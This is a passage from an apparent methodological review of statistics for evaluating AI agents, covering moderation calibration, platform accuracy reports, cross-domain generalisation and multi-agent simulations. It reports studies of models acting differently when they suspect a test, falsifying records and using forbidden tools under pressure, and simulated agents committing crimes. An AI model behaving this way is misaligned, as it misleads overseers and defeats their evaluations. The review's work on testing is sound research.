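The second term is the annotators' disagreement, which no agent can remove. For the post on which annotators split 60 to 40, the best possible score is 0.24, which an agent gets by reporting 60%. An agent that reports 95% scores 0.36. This method needs many annotators for each post, because with five the standard error of a 60% share is 22 percentage points. Evaluators must also choose whom to ask. People from a group that has reclaimed a slur may judge its use differently from people outside the group, who could outvote them on a randomly chosen panel.

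An agent's confidence that a post breaks the rules should match the share of annotators who label it a violation, but the agent should treat identical posts the same way. If 60% of annotators label a post a violation and the agent removes it in 60% of runs, people who posted the same thing will be treated differently. It would be fairer to apply one decision to all such posts, or to send them to human moderators and use their decisions to clarify the rule. A test should therefore score the agent's confidence against the distribution of annotators' labels and separately check that it acts consistently.

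### From classifying posts to moderating a platform

In all of these tests, the system classifies content. A moderation agent may also have to work out what a post means, choose a sanction and handle an appeal. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy in a prompt can't replace this work, because moderation depends on context, deliberation and a community's values.

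A scenario for testing a classifier can be a single labelled post, but an agent needs a simulated platform with conversations, account histories and tools to search them. Suppose a user writes "I know where you live". In one scenario, the earlier messages show two friends arranging a surprise party, and in another they show a stranger harassing someone. A system that sees only the post must give the same answer in both, so it will get one wrong. An agent can get both right, and evaluators can check its trajectory to see whether it read the conversation or guessed.

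Scenarios that test sanctions should vary the severity of the violation and the user's history. An agent that correctly identifies a mild insult but permanently bans a first-time offender has failed. The judge should therefore score the classification and the sanction separately, and the scenario should specify a range of acceptable sanctions where the rules allow more than one.

The agent should reconsider its decision when a user's appeal provides new evidence. If the user only complains more forcefully, the agent should change its decision only if the original was wrong. Testers need appeals against both correct and incorrect removals, because an agent that grants every appeal would fix every incorrect removal it reviews but also reverse every correct one.

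Even a good appeals process corrects only some errors. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 removals are wrong, 30 of the affected users appeal, and the agent restores 24 of their posts. It has handled 80% of these appeals correctly, but 76 of the 100 wrongful removals remain.

### What platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) calls for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Platforms can calculate precision from removed content alone, but recall also requires an estimate of the violations that the system left up. The regulation sets no method and leaves platforms to describe their own.

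Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported for July to December 2025, the first period with a common template. If a platform's accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R* all describe the same set of posts, the share of violations in that set must be

(1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

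The last column below applies this formula to six of the platforms, allowing for rounding where it matters.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 11% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
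| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100%, which is impossible |

YouTube's high accuracy is weak evidence that its system moderates well, because a system that removed nothing from the same set would also be 98.9% accurate. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of posts. They may be averages over several systems or countries.

TikTok's recall appears much higher than Facebook's, but the two figures probably have different denominators. A set in which 96% of posts are violations can't be a random sample of what people upload. Social Media Today gives the same figure, 93.8%, as the share of violating content that TikTok's automated systems acted on without human review. If TikTok reported this as its recall, the denominator includes only violations that TikTok found, so those missed by both its systems and its reviewers would not lower the figure.

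TikTok's later report, for January to June 2026, lists about 104 million removals in the EU, 94.1% of them automated (Social Media Today, 2026). If precision was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million of the automated removals were mistakes.

The same moderation errors can look common or rare depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that these mistakes affected fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second rate is much lower because most posts were never candidates for removal, but 0.1% of every 100 billion posts is still 100 million. Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures cover human reviewers as well as automated systems, so they don't show how well the AI performs alone.

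For missed violations, Meta publishes prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts. Adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence is a useful measure of what users see, but it doesn't measure the share of violations that Meta misses. It could be low because Meta removes most violations quickly or because few people post them. In March, Meta said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring and moderating systems both misread the same coded insult, it will be neither removed nor counted in the prevalence figure.

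Appeals don't give a reliable error rate for moderation decisions as a whole, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those affected. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged internally under the Digital Services Act, but this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that willingness to appeal varies between people and groups, so a group whose members rarely appeal could suffer many wrongful removals without affecting the figures much.

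Error rates for each language would help reveal such differences, and the Act requires the largest platforms to publish them. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, Pinterest reported none, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Even complete reports would leave out Swahili and other languages that aren't official in the EU.

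## Whether results from three domains carry over to others

Many studies test an agent in two or three domains and then generalise about how it behaves in high-stakes work. Testing more scenarios within those domains cannot justify the generalisation, because it also covers domains where the agent was not tested.

### The arithmetic of three domains

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of trading scenarios, 80% of crisis scenarios and 70% of moderation scenarios, with enough scenarios in each domain to make the rates almost exact. The average is 80%. For a claim about high-stakes work in general, the domain is the unit of analysis, so the sample size is three. The standard deviation of the three rates is 10 points, so the standard error of the average is 10/√3, or about 5.8 points.

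With so few observations, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. To allow for this, statisticians replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the *t*-distribution, which depends on the degrees of freedom (here, the number of domains minus one). With two degrees of freedom the multiplier is 4.30, so the 95% interval extends 25 points either side of 80%, from 55% to an impossible 105%. The table shows how the margin would shrink with more domains if the standard deviation stayed at 10 points.

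| Domains | Multiplier | Margin either side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 90 points |
| 3 | 4.30 | 25 points |
| 6 | 2.57 | 10 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 7 points |
| 18 | 2.11 | 5 points |

These margins apply to the average over all domains. A hospital that wants to predict how the agent would do in its own field needs a range for one new domain, which is wider. With three domains tested, the margin is 4.30 × 10 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 50 percentage points, so a success rate of 35% in the fourth domain would not be surprising. For the invented pilot, whose three rates are 100%, 100% and 75%, the average is 92%, with a margin of 36 points either side.

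Some studies make a weaker claim, about only the direction of an effect. Suppose a warning in the agent's instructions reduces failures in all three domains. If the warning had no real effect, failures would be equally likely to rise or fall in each domain, and the probability of all three changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. This calculation is called a sign test. If five domains all changed in the same direction, the probability would be 0.06, and six would be needed to get below 0.05.

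### Domains chosen for convenience

Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because they assume that the domains are a random sample. Random sampling needs a list to draw from, and no agreed list of high-stakes domains exists. It isn't even clear what counts as a single domain, since crisis support by text and by telephone could be one or two.

Testers usually pick domains that they know or that are easy to simulate and score. These domains may have clearer rules than most. If so, the agent's average score will be too high, and confidence intervals won't account for the bias. Such convenience sampling is common in AI testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

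Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, suggest building the missing list from an existing classification of industries, with broad sectors at the top and specific tasks at the bottom. Developers who call an agent "generalizable" would then have to say where in the hierarchy it had performed well, such as web tasks, then travel, then ticket booking. Testers could also pick branches of the list at random. But industries are grouped by what they produce, which may have little to do with what makes work hard for an agent. For example, a bank's fraud desk and a platform's moderation team belong to different sectors, yet both decide whether a stranger's message is genuine.

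### When a shared mechanism can replace sampling

Scientists often generalise from a few cases without random sampling, because they know why the cases behave as they do. For example, a few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, since it will behave in much the same way on other roads. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that this reasoning does not apply to agents, because their behaviour is too complex for anyone to assume that it will be similar elsewhere, and a few serious departures can change the verdict on an agent's safety.

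The objection that three domains are too few to generalise from is strong against a broad claim such as "this agent is careful", but weaker against a claim about one specific cause. If an agent sells shares after a false headline because it treats whatever its tools return as true, it is likely to also remove a harmless post when someone attaches a forged complaint, and to close a crisis case when a false note in the file records that a relative has arrived. The claim about the cause applies to any domain where a tool can return something false, even if the testers tried only a few.

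To show that a suspected cause explains an agent's behaviour, testers need to change that cause alone, for example by marking a headline as unconfirmed, and see the behaviour change. They also need to show that the agent can do the task properly when the cause is absent, which rules out incompetence as the explanation. And they should be able to predict where the effect will disappear.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three kinds of surrounding software. One kind, map-reduce, splits a request into pieces, gives each to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The intermediate messages showed that the splitting step usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The options appeared in 75 of 150 requests before splitting, but in at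 most five of the pieces at any one position. In a separate, exploratory experiment, software that gave every copy the full question left the multiple-choice total unchanged, at 772 acceptable answers out of 1,100. This is good evidence that losing the answer options lowered measured safety, and it implies that map-reduce will do harm wherever it discards information the task depends on.

Causes that sound like personality traits are a much less dependable guide to whether results carry over. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened one tendency at a time in three models and measured the effect on 23 other tendencies. When they trained on examples, the best forecast of the side effects came from training other models in the same way, and its correlation with the results was 0.71. Forecasts that Claude Opus 5.5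 made from descriptions of the tests reached only about 0.35. Training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. A plausible explanation based on an agent's character therefore needs testing in each new setting.

### Whether a tendency in one domain predicts it in another

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether results carry over between domains. Six models were given three tasks: flying a drone in uncertain wind, sorting emergency patients and investing money. The last two are close to crisis support and trading. In each task, a model first rated the danger and then chose how cautious to be, which let the team separate willingness to take risks from misjudging them. Five models kept the same order, from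 boldest to most cautious, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money.

Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between tasks once they leave out Grok 4, but a buyer would need to know about that exception. Even if the six models were a random sample, one exception in six gives an exact 95% interval of 0.4% to 64% for the share of models that would change rank between tasks in this way. The ranking by how strongly models reacted to rising danger was less stable and changed from task to task.

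Forecasting bias also seems to depend mainly on the model. In *OptimismBench* (2026), the subject of the question accounted for only 1.4% of the variance in how optimistic models' forecasts were. Two models differed by 30 points on whether people would keep up healthy habits. However, the benchmark used the same kind of forecasting question for every subject, so its domains differed less than trading and crisis support do.

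The largest body of evidence on agents at work comes from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 345,667 trajectories from 80 models and analysed a balanced sample of about 28,000. They measured 318 features, such as how often an agent states a plan before acting. Of these, 179 were stable when a model repeated the same type of task, and 118 of the 179 also carried over between types of task. The threshold for carrying over was low, an average correlation of 0.3. Most of the features describe working style, and an agent that always states its plan may still plan something harmful.

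Studies disagree on whether models that do well on one safety measure also do well on others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty under pressure and resistance to manipulation. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest, and a single factor explained 60.2% of the variance. Self-preservation was the only behaviour negatively related to that factor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models across 56 benchmarks and found that rankings often agreed only weakly, even between safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing.

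The scoring method may explain much of this disagreement. Petrova and Burden used one model to judge every behaviour on one five-point scale, so a bias in that model towards a certain style would have pushed all 37 scores in the same direction. Its scores agreed well with people's on a sample of 50 scenarios, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Desai and colleagues' data on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Petrova and Burden also point out that they had fewer models than behaviours, and that developers may train for all these behaviours together.

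Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, applied each of five benchmarks' scoring methods to the questions from all five, to separate the effect of the questions from that of the scoring. One set of answers was scored 97% unsafe under one method and about 12% unsafe under another. Rankings of the 13 models agreed fairly well between benchmarks for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. This is discouraging for content moderation, where hate is a central category, because the hate rankings didn't carry over even to other tests of hate.

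Two smaller results show how easily a study can claim too much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 models on bad examples from programming and from medicine to see whether the damage spread to their other answers. The two kinds of training agreed on whether a model was vulnerable in 10 of the 12 cases, but the p-value was 0.072, above the usual 0.05 threshold. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) measured how extreme two Claude models' choices were. When the questions changed from dilemmas to matters of taste, the models kept their order, but the measure fell from 0.34 to 0.03 in one and from 0.77 to 0.53 in the other. The paper does not call this evidence of a general tendency, which it says would take many models and several domains. A helpline would also need to know how often each agent fails, which can't be learned from knowing which one is safer.

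Results in one domain may also predict results in another without the reverse being true. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used records of models' work in one field to predict their ability in another. Records of coding and cybersecurity work predicted ability in maths and science about as well as records from those fields did. Maths records predicted coding ability with 18 times the error of coding records, and science records with 11 times the error. This suggests that results from long tasks with tools predict question-answering ability better than question-answering results predict performance on such tasks.

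### What can change between the test and everyday use

An agent can also behave differently within a domain that testers covered, if the conditions of use differ from those of the test.

Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, scores were 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each version needed its own scoring method, so these gaps combine the effects of removing the options and changing the scoring.

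**Language.** In the international joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues found that one agent's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across nine languages and the other's from about 14% to 35%. Each rate comes from 156 tasks run once. If the first agent were equally safe in every language, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points between its best and worst scores, or a smaller one because the tasks were translations of each other. The observed gap is twice that. But some translations broke the tools, and different annotators marked each language, so the agent's behaviour explains only part of the gap. English had the highest pass rate for one agent but not the other. Seah and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to generalise from. Other tests confirm that sensitivity to language depends on the model. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4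 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of yes-or-no votes, and a Mistral model did so on 50%.

Results can change with the tools and software around a model. The average loss under map-reduce was 7.3 points, but the effect was not always a loss. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Smaller differences in software also matter. In crisis support, chatbots' results differed between their apps and direct access, and in trading, interface settings affected the results.

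**Users.** Gringras cites a test in which all five models gave less information about a clinical case when a patient asked than when a physician did. In Mock and colleagues' study of simulated teenagers, how the user reacted shifted one failure rate by 17.6 points.

**Model version.** A result for one version of a model is a poor guide to the next. Among the 80 models Zhao and colleagues studied, newer ones tended to make less use of a style that addresses the user as a partner, with words such as "we" and "please" (the correlation with release date was −0.68). Safety can also change abruptly, as it did on one of the riskiest suicide questions between GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

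Long interactions give an agent more chances to fail. If the chance of a lapse is 1% at each turn, the chance of at least one lapse in fifty turns is 39%. It is harder to establish whether the chance per turn also rises, because the increase that Weilnhammer and colleagues saw may partly reflect the design of their test.

**Recognising a test.** *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. If a model behaved perfectly in those 9% and failed in 10% of the rest, the measured failure rate would be 9.1% instead of 10%, a small error. The error could be much larger if the model often recognised tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who refused to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often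 mentioned that it might be in a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which it barely affected the answers of open-weight models. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models that they were being evaluated. This tended to reduce false reporting and the use of forbidden tools, though only weakly. It also tended to lower the models' scores on hazardous questions relative to harmless ones, which counted as misconduct because the models were supposed to answer as well as they could. Knowing about a test may therefore make a model look safer on some measures and less honest on others.

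### Tests that justify a wider claim

A claim about untested domains is more credible if the testers predict the result in a new domain before testing there. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did something close to this with kidney-disease screening, a social deduction game and forecasts of social science experiments. They assumed that a model's answers about a case all reflect one number, its degree of belief. They fitted the link between belief and decisions in two domains, then used it to predict decisions in the third. The predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation for the most capable models and much less for weaker ones. This shows that the link between belief and action carries over, but the method also used some of the model's other answers about each new case, so it did not predict decisions without any data from the new domain.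 All the decisions were single choices between two options.

A held-out prediction is stronger evidence when a simple guess would have been wrong. If most agents score around 90% on most tasks, predicting 90% in a new domain proves little. Predicting which scenarios the agent will fail is a harder test.

Varying one factor at a time shows what causes a failure. Qi and colleagues kept the model and task fixed and changed one condition. Adding a hint that the organisation reported things differently raised the rate of false records from 1.2% to 24.8%. The hint increased false reporting in 18 of 35 combinations of model and scenario and reduced it in none. When the permitted tool failed permanently instead of temporarily, models used the forbidden tool more often in 18 of 21 combinations. Raising the stakes had no consistent effect. Under ordinary conditions, the same models mostly reported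 truthfully and used the permitted tool, so inability doesn't explain the failures.

Changing one factor at a time from a common baseline requires few test conditions but can miss effects that appear only when factors are combined. For seven factors with two settings each, this method requires eight conditions, while testing every combination requires 128. Since the effect of map-reduce changed sign between models, testers should at least combine the factors they expect to interact.

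Scenarios should also differ in the features that might affect the results. Four market episodes that all involve a false headline and a falling price provide little more evidence than one. Testers could vary whether the information is true, whether the request is urgent and whether the action can be undone, which gives eight types of scenario for each domain. Using the same eight types in every domain makes the results comparable.

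Evaluations should report results for each domain separately, because an average of 80% can hide a domain at 70%. Gringras estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would distinguish models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.25 with an interval of 0 to 0.88. A buyer can't base a decision on the combined score, because with an interval that wide it could be nearly worthless or very good at distinguishing models.

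### What the invented pilot may print

The invented pilot meets only the last of these standards, and only if its report gives the three scores separately. It included no prediction, varied no factor and had four scenarios per domain. Its results would support this sentence: "In one run of each of 12 scenarios that we wrote ourselves, this version of the agent acted acceptably in all four scenarios in two domains and in three of four in the third." The report should also name the domains and, as *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) recommends, state which dated version of the model was tested and which population the claim covers. The results would not support "The agent handles high-stakes work correctly 92% of the time", or even "The agent is reliable in crisis support".

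A small extension of the evaluation would support a more useful claim. Suppose the testers suspect that the agent acts on urgent claims without checking them. They write ten pairs of scenarios in a fourth domain, insurance. The two scenarios in each pair are identical except that the urgent claim is already confirmed in one of them. Before running the scenarios, the testers predict that the agent will fail mainly on the unconfirmed versions. If it fails only the unconfirmed version in nine pairs and handles both versions in the tenth, the sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.004.

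The report could then add: "The agent often acted on unconfirmed urgent claims in insurance, as we had predicted from its behaviour elsewhere." That would give a hospital good reason to check for the same weakness before using the agent, though the hospital would still have to measure how often the agent fails there.

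## How many independent populations a claim about systemic effects needs

A simulation with a million agents can give a very precise result that a second simulation would contradict. Suppose agents join a platform one at a time and each recommends one of two songs. Both songs start with one recommendation, and each new agent picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the recommendations so far. By the millionth agent, the shares have almost stopped moving. If song A has 71%, a tester who treats the agents as independent would report a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. But in this process, known as Pólya's urn, song A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% across repeated populations. The result from one population is therefore almost no help in predicting the next, even with a million agents.

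The unit of analysis for a claim about a systemic effect is therefore the population run, however many agents the population contains. But Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, point to work with OASIS, a simulator for up to a million agents, that calculated confidence intervals from the posts and comments within one simulation. They tested the assumption behind such intervals with groups of eight copies of one model. The copies received private briefings, discussed a budget for 30 rounds and then answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. Other groups received the same briefings but had no discussion. In one of the two budget scenarios, the answers changed more in each of the eight groups that talked than in any of the five that didn't (*p* = 0.0008).

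The shift was small, at about 0.18 points per personality trait, and agents that spent the same number of steps writing alone shifted nearly as much. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of long history than for an effect of conversation. The correlation within a group matters more for the statistics. The highest intraclass correlation Zheng and colleagues estimated was 0.129, which makes eight agents equivalent to about four independent ones. If the same correlation held in a population of 400, those agents would be equivalent to about eight independent ones, and so would a million agents. These effective sample sizes apply to claims about a typical agent, while the whole population still counts as one observation for a claim about the collective outcome.

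### Parallel populations that differed only by chance

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) ran many populations under the same conditions. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Some of the markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

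In the new version, agents acted one after another. Each had an age, a gender, a country and favourite genres. It saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the team created 17 separate populations, or "worlds":

| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
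| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Random order, with recommendation counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Most recommended first, with counts |

In total, there were 168,480 agents in 221 worlds. One independent world per model was enough because the agents in it couldn't affect each other, so each counts as a separate observation. The influence worlds needed repeating because every agent in them reacted to the agents before it.

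The first of two main measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a world's results with what the same model recommends when it sees no counts:

*D* = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) log[*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)]

Here *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of recommendations in the influence world and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world. *D* is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds in the same condition, taken over all 48 songs and all 28 pairs of worlds.

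Under strong influence, unpredictability averaged 0.0239 across the models, which means that a song's share differed by about 2.4 percentage points between two worlds. That is more than the average share of 2.1%. Without counts, the difference was about 0.3 points. All eight worlds used the same model, songs and procedure, so they differed only by chance, such as which agents came first and what they picked. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B, the choices of the first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with those of the agents who followed. The songs' popularity in these worlds correlated at only 0.118 with their popularity in the independent world.

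The models' divergence averaged about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. In these two conditions, models without step-by-step reasoning diverged 2.4 and 3.2 times as far as reasoning models, and they were nearly twice as unpredictable. Three reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence. In 15 of the 16 human markets, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did, but the models showed no consistent tendency toward such correction.

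Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is rough, because the people heard music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose four. The comparison between models is fairer, since all 13 did the same task. Under strong influence, models with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less (rank correlation −0.85). None of the 13 is among the strongest models of late 2026, so newer ones may follow the crowd less on a task this simple.

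Eight worlds per condition were plenty to show that counts make outcomes less predictable, because the effect was so large, but they give a less precise estimate of its size. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation between worlds could be anywhere from two-thirds to twice the value estimated from eight. Eight worlds with 48 songs each give 384 pairs of shares to correlate with the independent world. The paper rightly reports no significance test for that correlation, because songs in one world share a history and their shares must add up to 100%.

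### Emergence World

In May 2026, the company Emergence AI published results from five simulated towns in which ten agents could talk, vote, work, steal and set fire to buildings. Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models. Each town was meant to last 15 days.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
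| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about 4 days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 |

Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), reported these results as differences between the models, under a headline saying that "Claude was the safest", and did not mention repeated runs. Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, says that the team ran each configuration "several times", that the general pattern was consistent, and that the figures come from one representative run.

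The full paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), repeats this without giving the number of runs or the results of the other runs. It says it does not rank the models statistically, yet it defines its crime measure by treating a high count under identical rules as a tendency "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". A later paper, *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), states that the company ran one world per model, which contradicts the company's own account. In either case, results have been published for only one world per model.

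How much this matters depends on how much such towns vary from run to run. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the published material and ran it several times with a newer Grok model. Three runs with identical rules had between 0 and 33 crimes, and between two and seven of the ten agents survived. They then used five pairs of runs to compare two systems for punishing crime, one in which the software could prove every valid report of a crime and one in which it could prove only some.

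| Pair | Crimes when some reports led to proof | Crimes when all valid reports did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 123 |
| 2 | 68 | 89 |
| 3 | 46 | 13 |
| 4 | 67 | 33 |
| 5 | 65 | 2 |
| Total | 267 | 260 |

A team that had run only one pair could have concluded that certain proof increases crime sixfold, if it was the first pair, or nearly eliminates it, if it was the fifth. These towns ran for only three simulated days, and the researchers work for the company whose record-keeping system they were testing, so the figures may not match the original town's variation. But they show that a gap of 60 or even 100 crimes between two single runs can be due to chance.

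The gap between Claude's 0 and Gemini's 683 is much larger, and if the repeated runs were as consistent as the company says, the models probably behave differently in this town. Publishing those runs could settle the question. With three runs per model, even if every run of one model scored higher than every run of the other, the *p*-value would be 0.10, as Zheng and colleagues note for their own smaller tests, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. With four runs each, it would be 0.03. Comparing all ten pairs of towns with a Bonferroni correction would take six runs each. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a reporting checklist for social simulations with language models, calls for the two missing facts, the number of replications and the unit over which the researchers measured variation.

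The claims about mixing models rest on even less evidence. Emergence AI concludes that peaceful Claude agents learned coercion from their neighbours in the mixed town. By the paper's count, the two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Grok agents broke rules in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town and 4.6% in their own. The difference could be due to a calming influence or to one unusual town. Agents running the same model also behaved differently from one another. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, while a third committed three.

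### A real fleet with one history

The 3,505 agents in the DX Terminal Pro fleet traded real money in a real market rather than a simulation. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. The agents' portfolios also grew more alike over the 21 days. The average overlap between two agents' portfolios rose from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 (no tokens in common) to 1 (exactly the same tokens).

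This is good evidence that waves of selling happen in such a fleet. But all 3,878 waves come from one run of one model in one market, so we can't tell how much the number would vary if the same fleet started again. The organisers also regularly eliminated the weakest token, which gave every agent a reason to sell it whatever the others did, and no comparison fleet with a mixture of models faced the same eliminations.

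### How many runs, and what they would cost

The rule of three applies to population runs as it does to single-agent runs. Suppose testers simulate a market of 400 agents, each making 15 decisions, and define in advance what counts as a crash. Each run then takes 6,000 model calls.

| Population runs without a crash | 95% upper limit on the crash rate | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6,000 |
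| 8 | 31% | 48,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 354,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,794,000 |

If none of eight markets crashes, the result is still compatible with a crash rate of up to 31%. Increasing each market to 4,000 agents would multiply the cost by ten without lowering that limit, because there would still be only eight markets.

A claim about how deep crashes are can need far fewer runs than a claim about how often they happen. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the agents deepened a crash by about 8 percentage points. If crash depth had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs (an invented figure), about eight runs with the agents and eight without would give 80% power to detect a difference of that size. Distinguishing a crash rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 population runs per condition, or 1.2 million calls.

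A fuller study might combine five population sizes, three mixtures of models and two kinds of shock, making 30 conditions. With 59 runs of each and an average of 400 agents, it would need about 10.6 million calls. DX Terminal Pro used 7.5 million on its single history, so a company or a regulator could feasibly run a study of this size. The cost would depend heavily on the model. In the replay of 416 trading situations by Barton and colleagues, Qwen 3.7 Plus cost $8.25 and Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61. At the same cost per decision, the full study would cost about $210,000 with Qwen 3.7 Plus and $5.2 million with Claude Fable 5.

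Testers could avoid most of these calls by starting with eight runs in all 30 conditions, which takes 1.44 million calls, and then making 59 new runs in the three conditions that matter most, which takes another 1.06 million. The second set must be new because the testers would have picked those conditions after seeing the first results. Small populations need even fewer calls. In its demonstration, *ODD+LLM* ran eight versions of an experiment on social conventions 20 times each, using about 32,000 calls in total.

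Fifty-nine runs that all use the same instructions support a claim about only those instructions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that small choices of model, prompt, agent profile or interaction rules can grow into large differences in the collective outcome. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) measures whether interaction amplifies or dampens such changes. Testers can cover part of this variation with little extra work by drawing a different wording and a different set of profiles for each of the 59 runs. The 5% limit then applies to the whole range of wordings and profiles they drew from.

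### A staged programme

Population runs are expensive, so testers should first learn what they can by testing agents individually. They should start by measuring individual decisions well over many different market episodes, for example how often an agent sells after a 5% fall.

The second stage is to measure how strongly copies of the agent agree. If each of *N* agents sells with probability *p*, and any two agents' decisions have correlation ρ, the share of agents that sell has variance

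*p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

If 400 agents each have a 10% chance (*p*) of selling on a given day, the standard deviation of the share that sells is 1.5 percentage points when the agents are independent and 13.5 points when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.2. A day on which 40% sell is practically impossible in the first case but only about two standard deviations above average in the second. Adding agents barely reduces the second figure, because the variance due to correlation doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows. For copies of one agent facing the same news, ρ is the intraclass correlation between runs of one scenario. When that correlation is high, repeated runs add little information and copies tend to sell together. Testers who have already repeated runs of the same scenarios may therefore be able to estimate ρ from those results.

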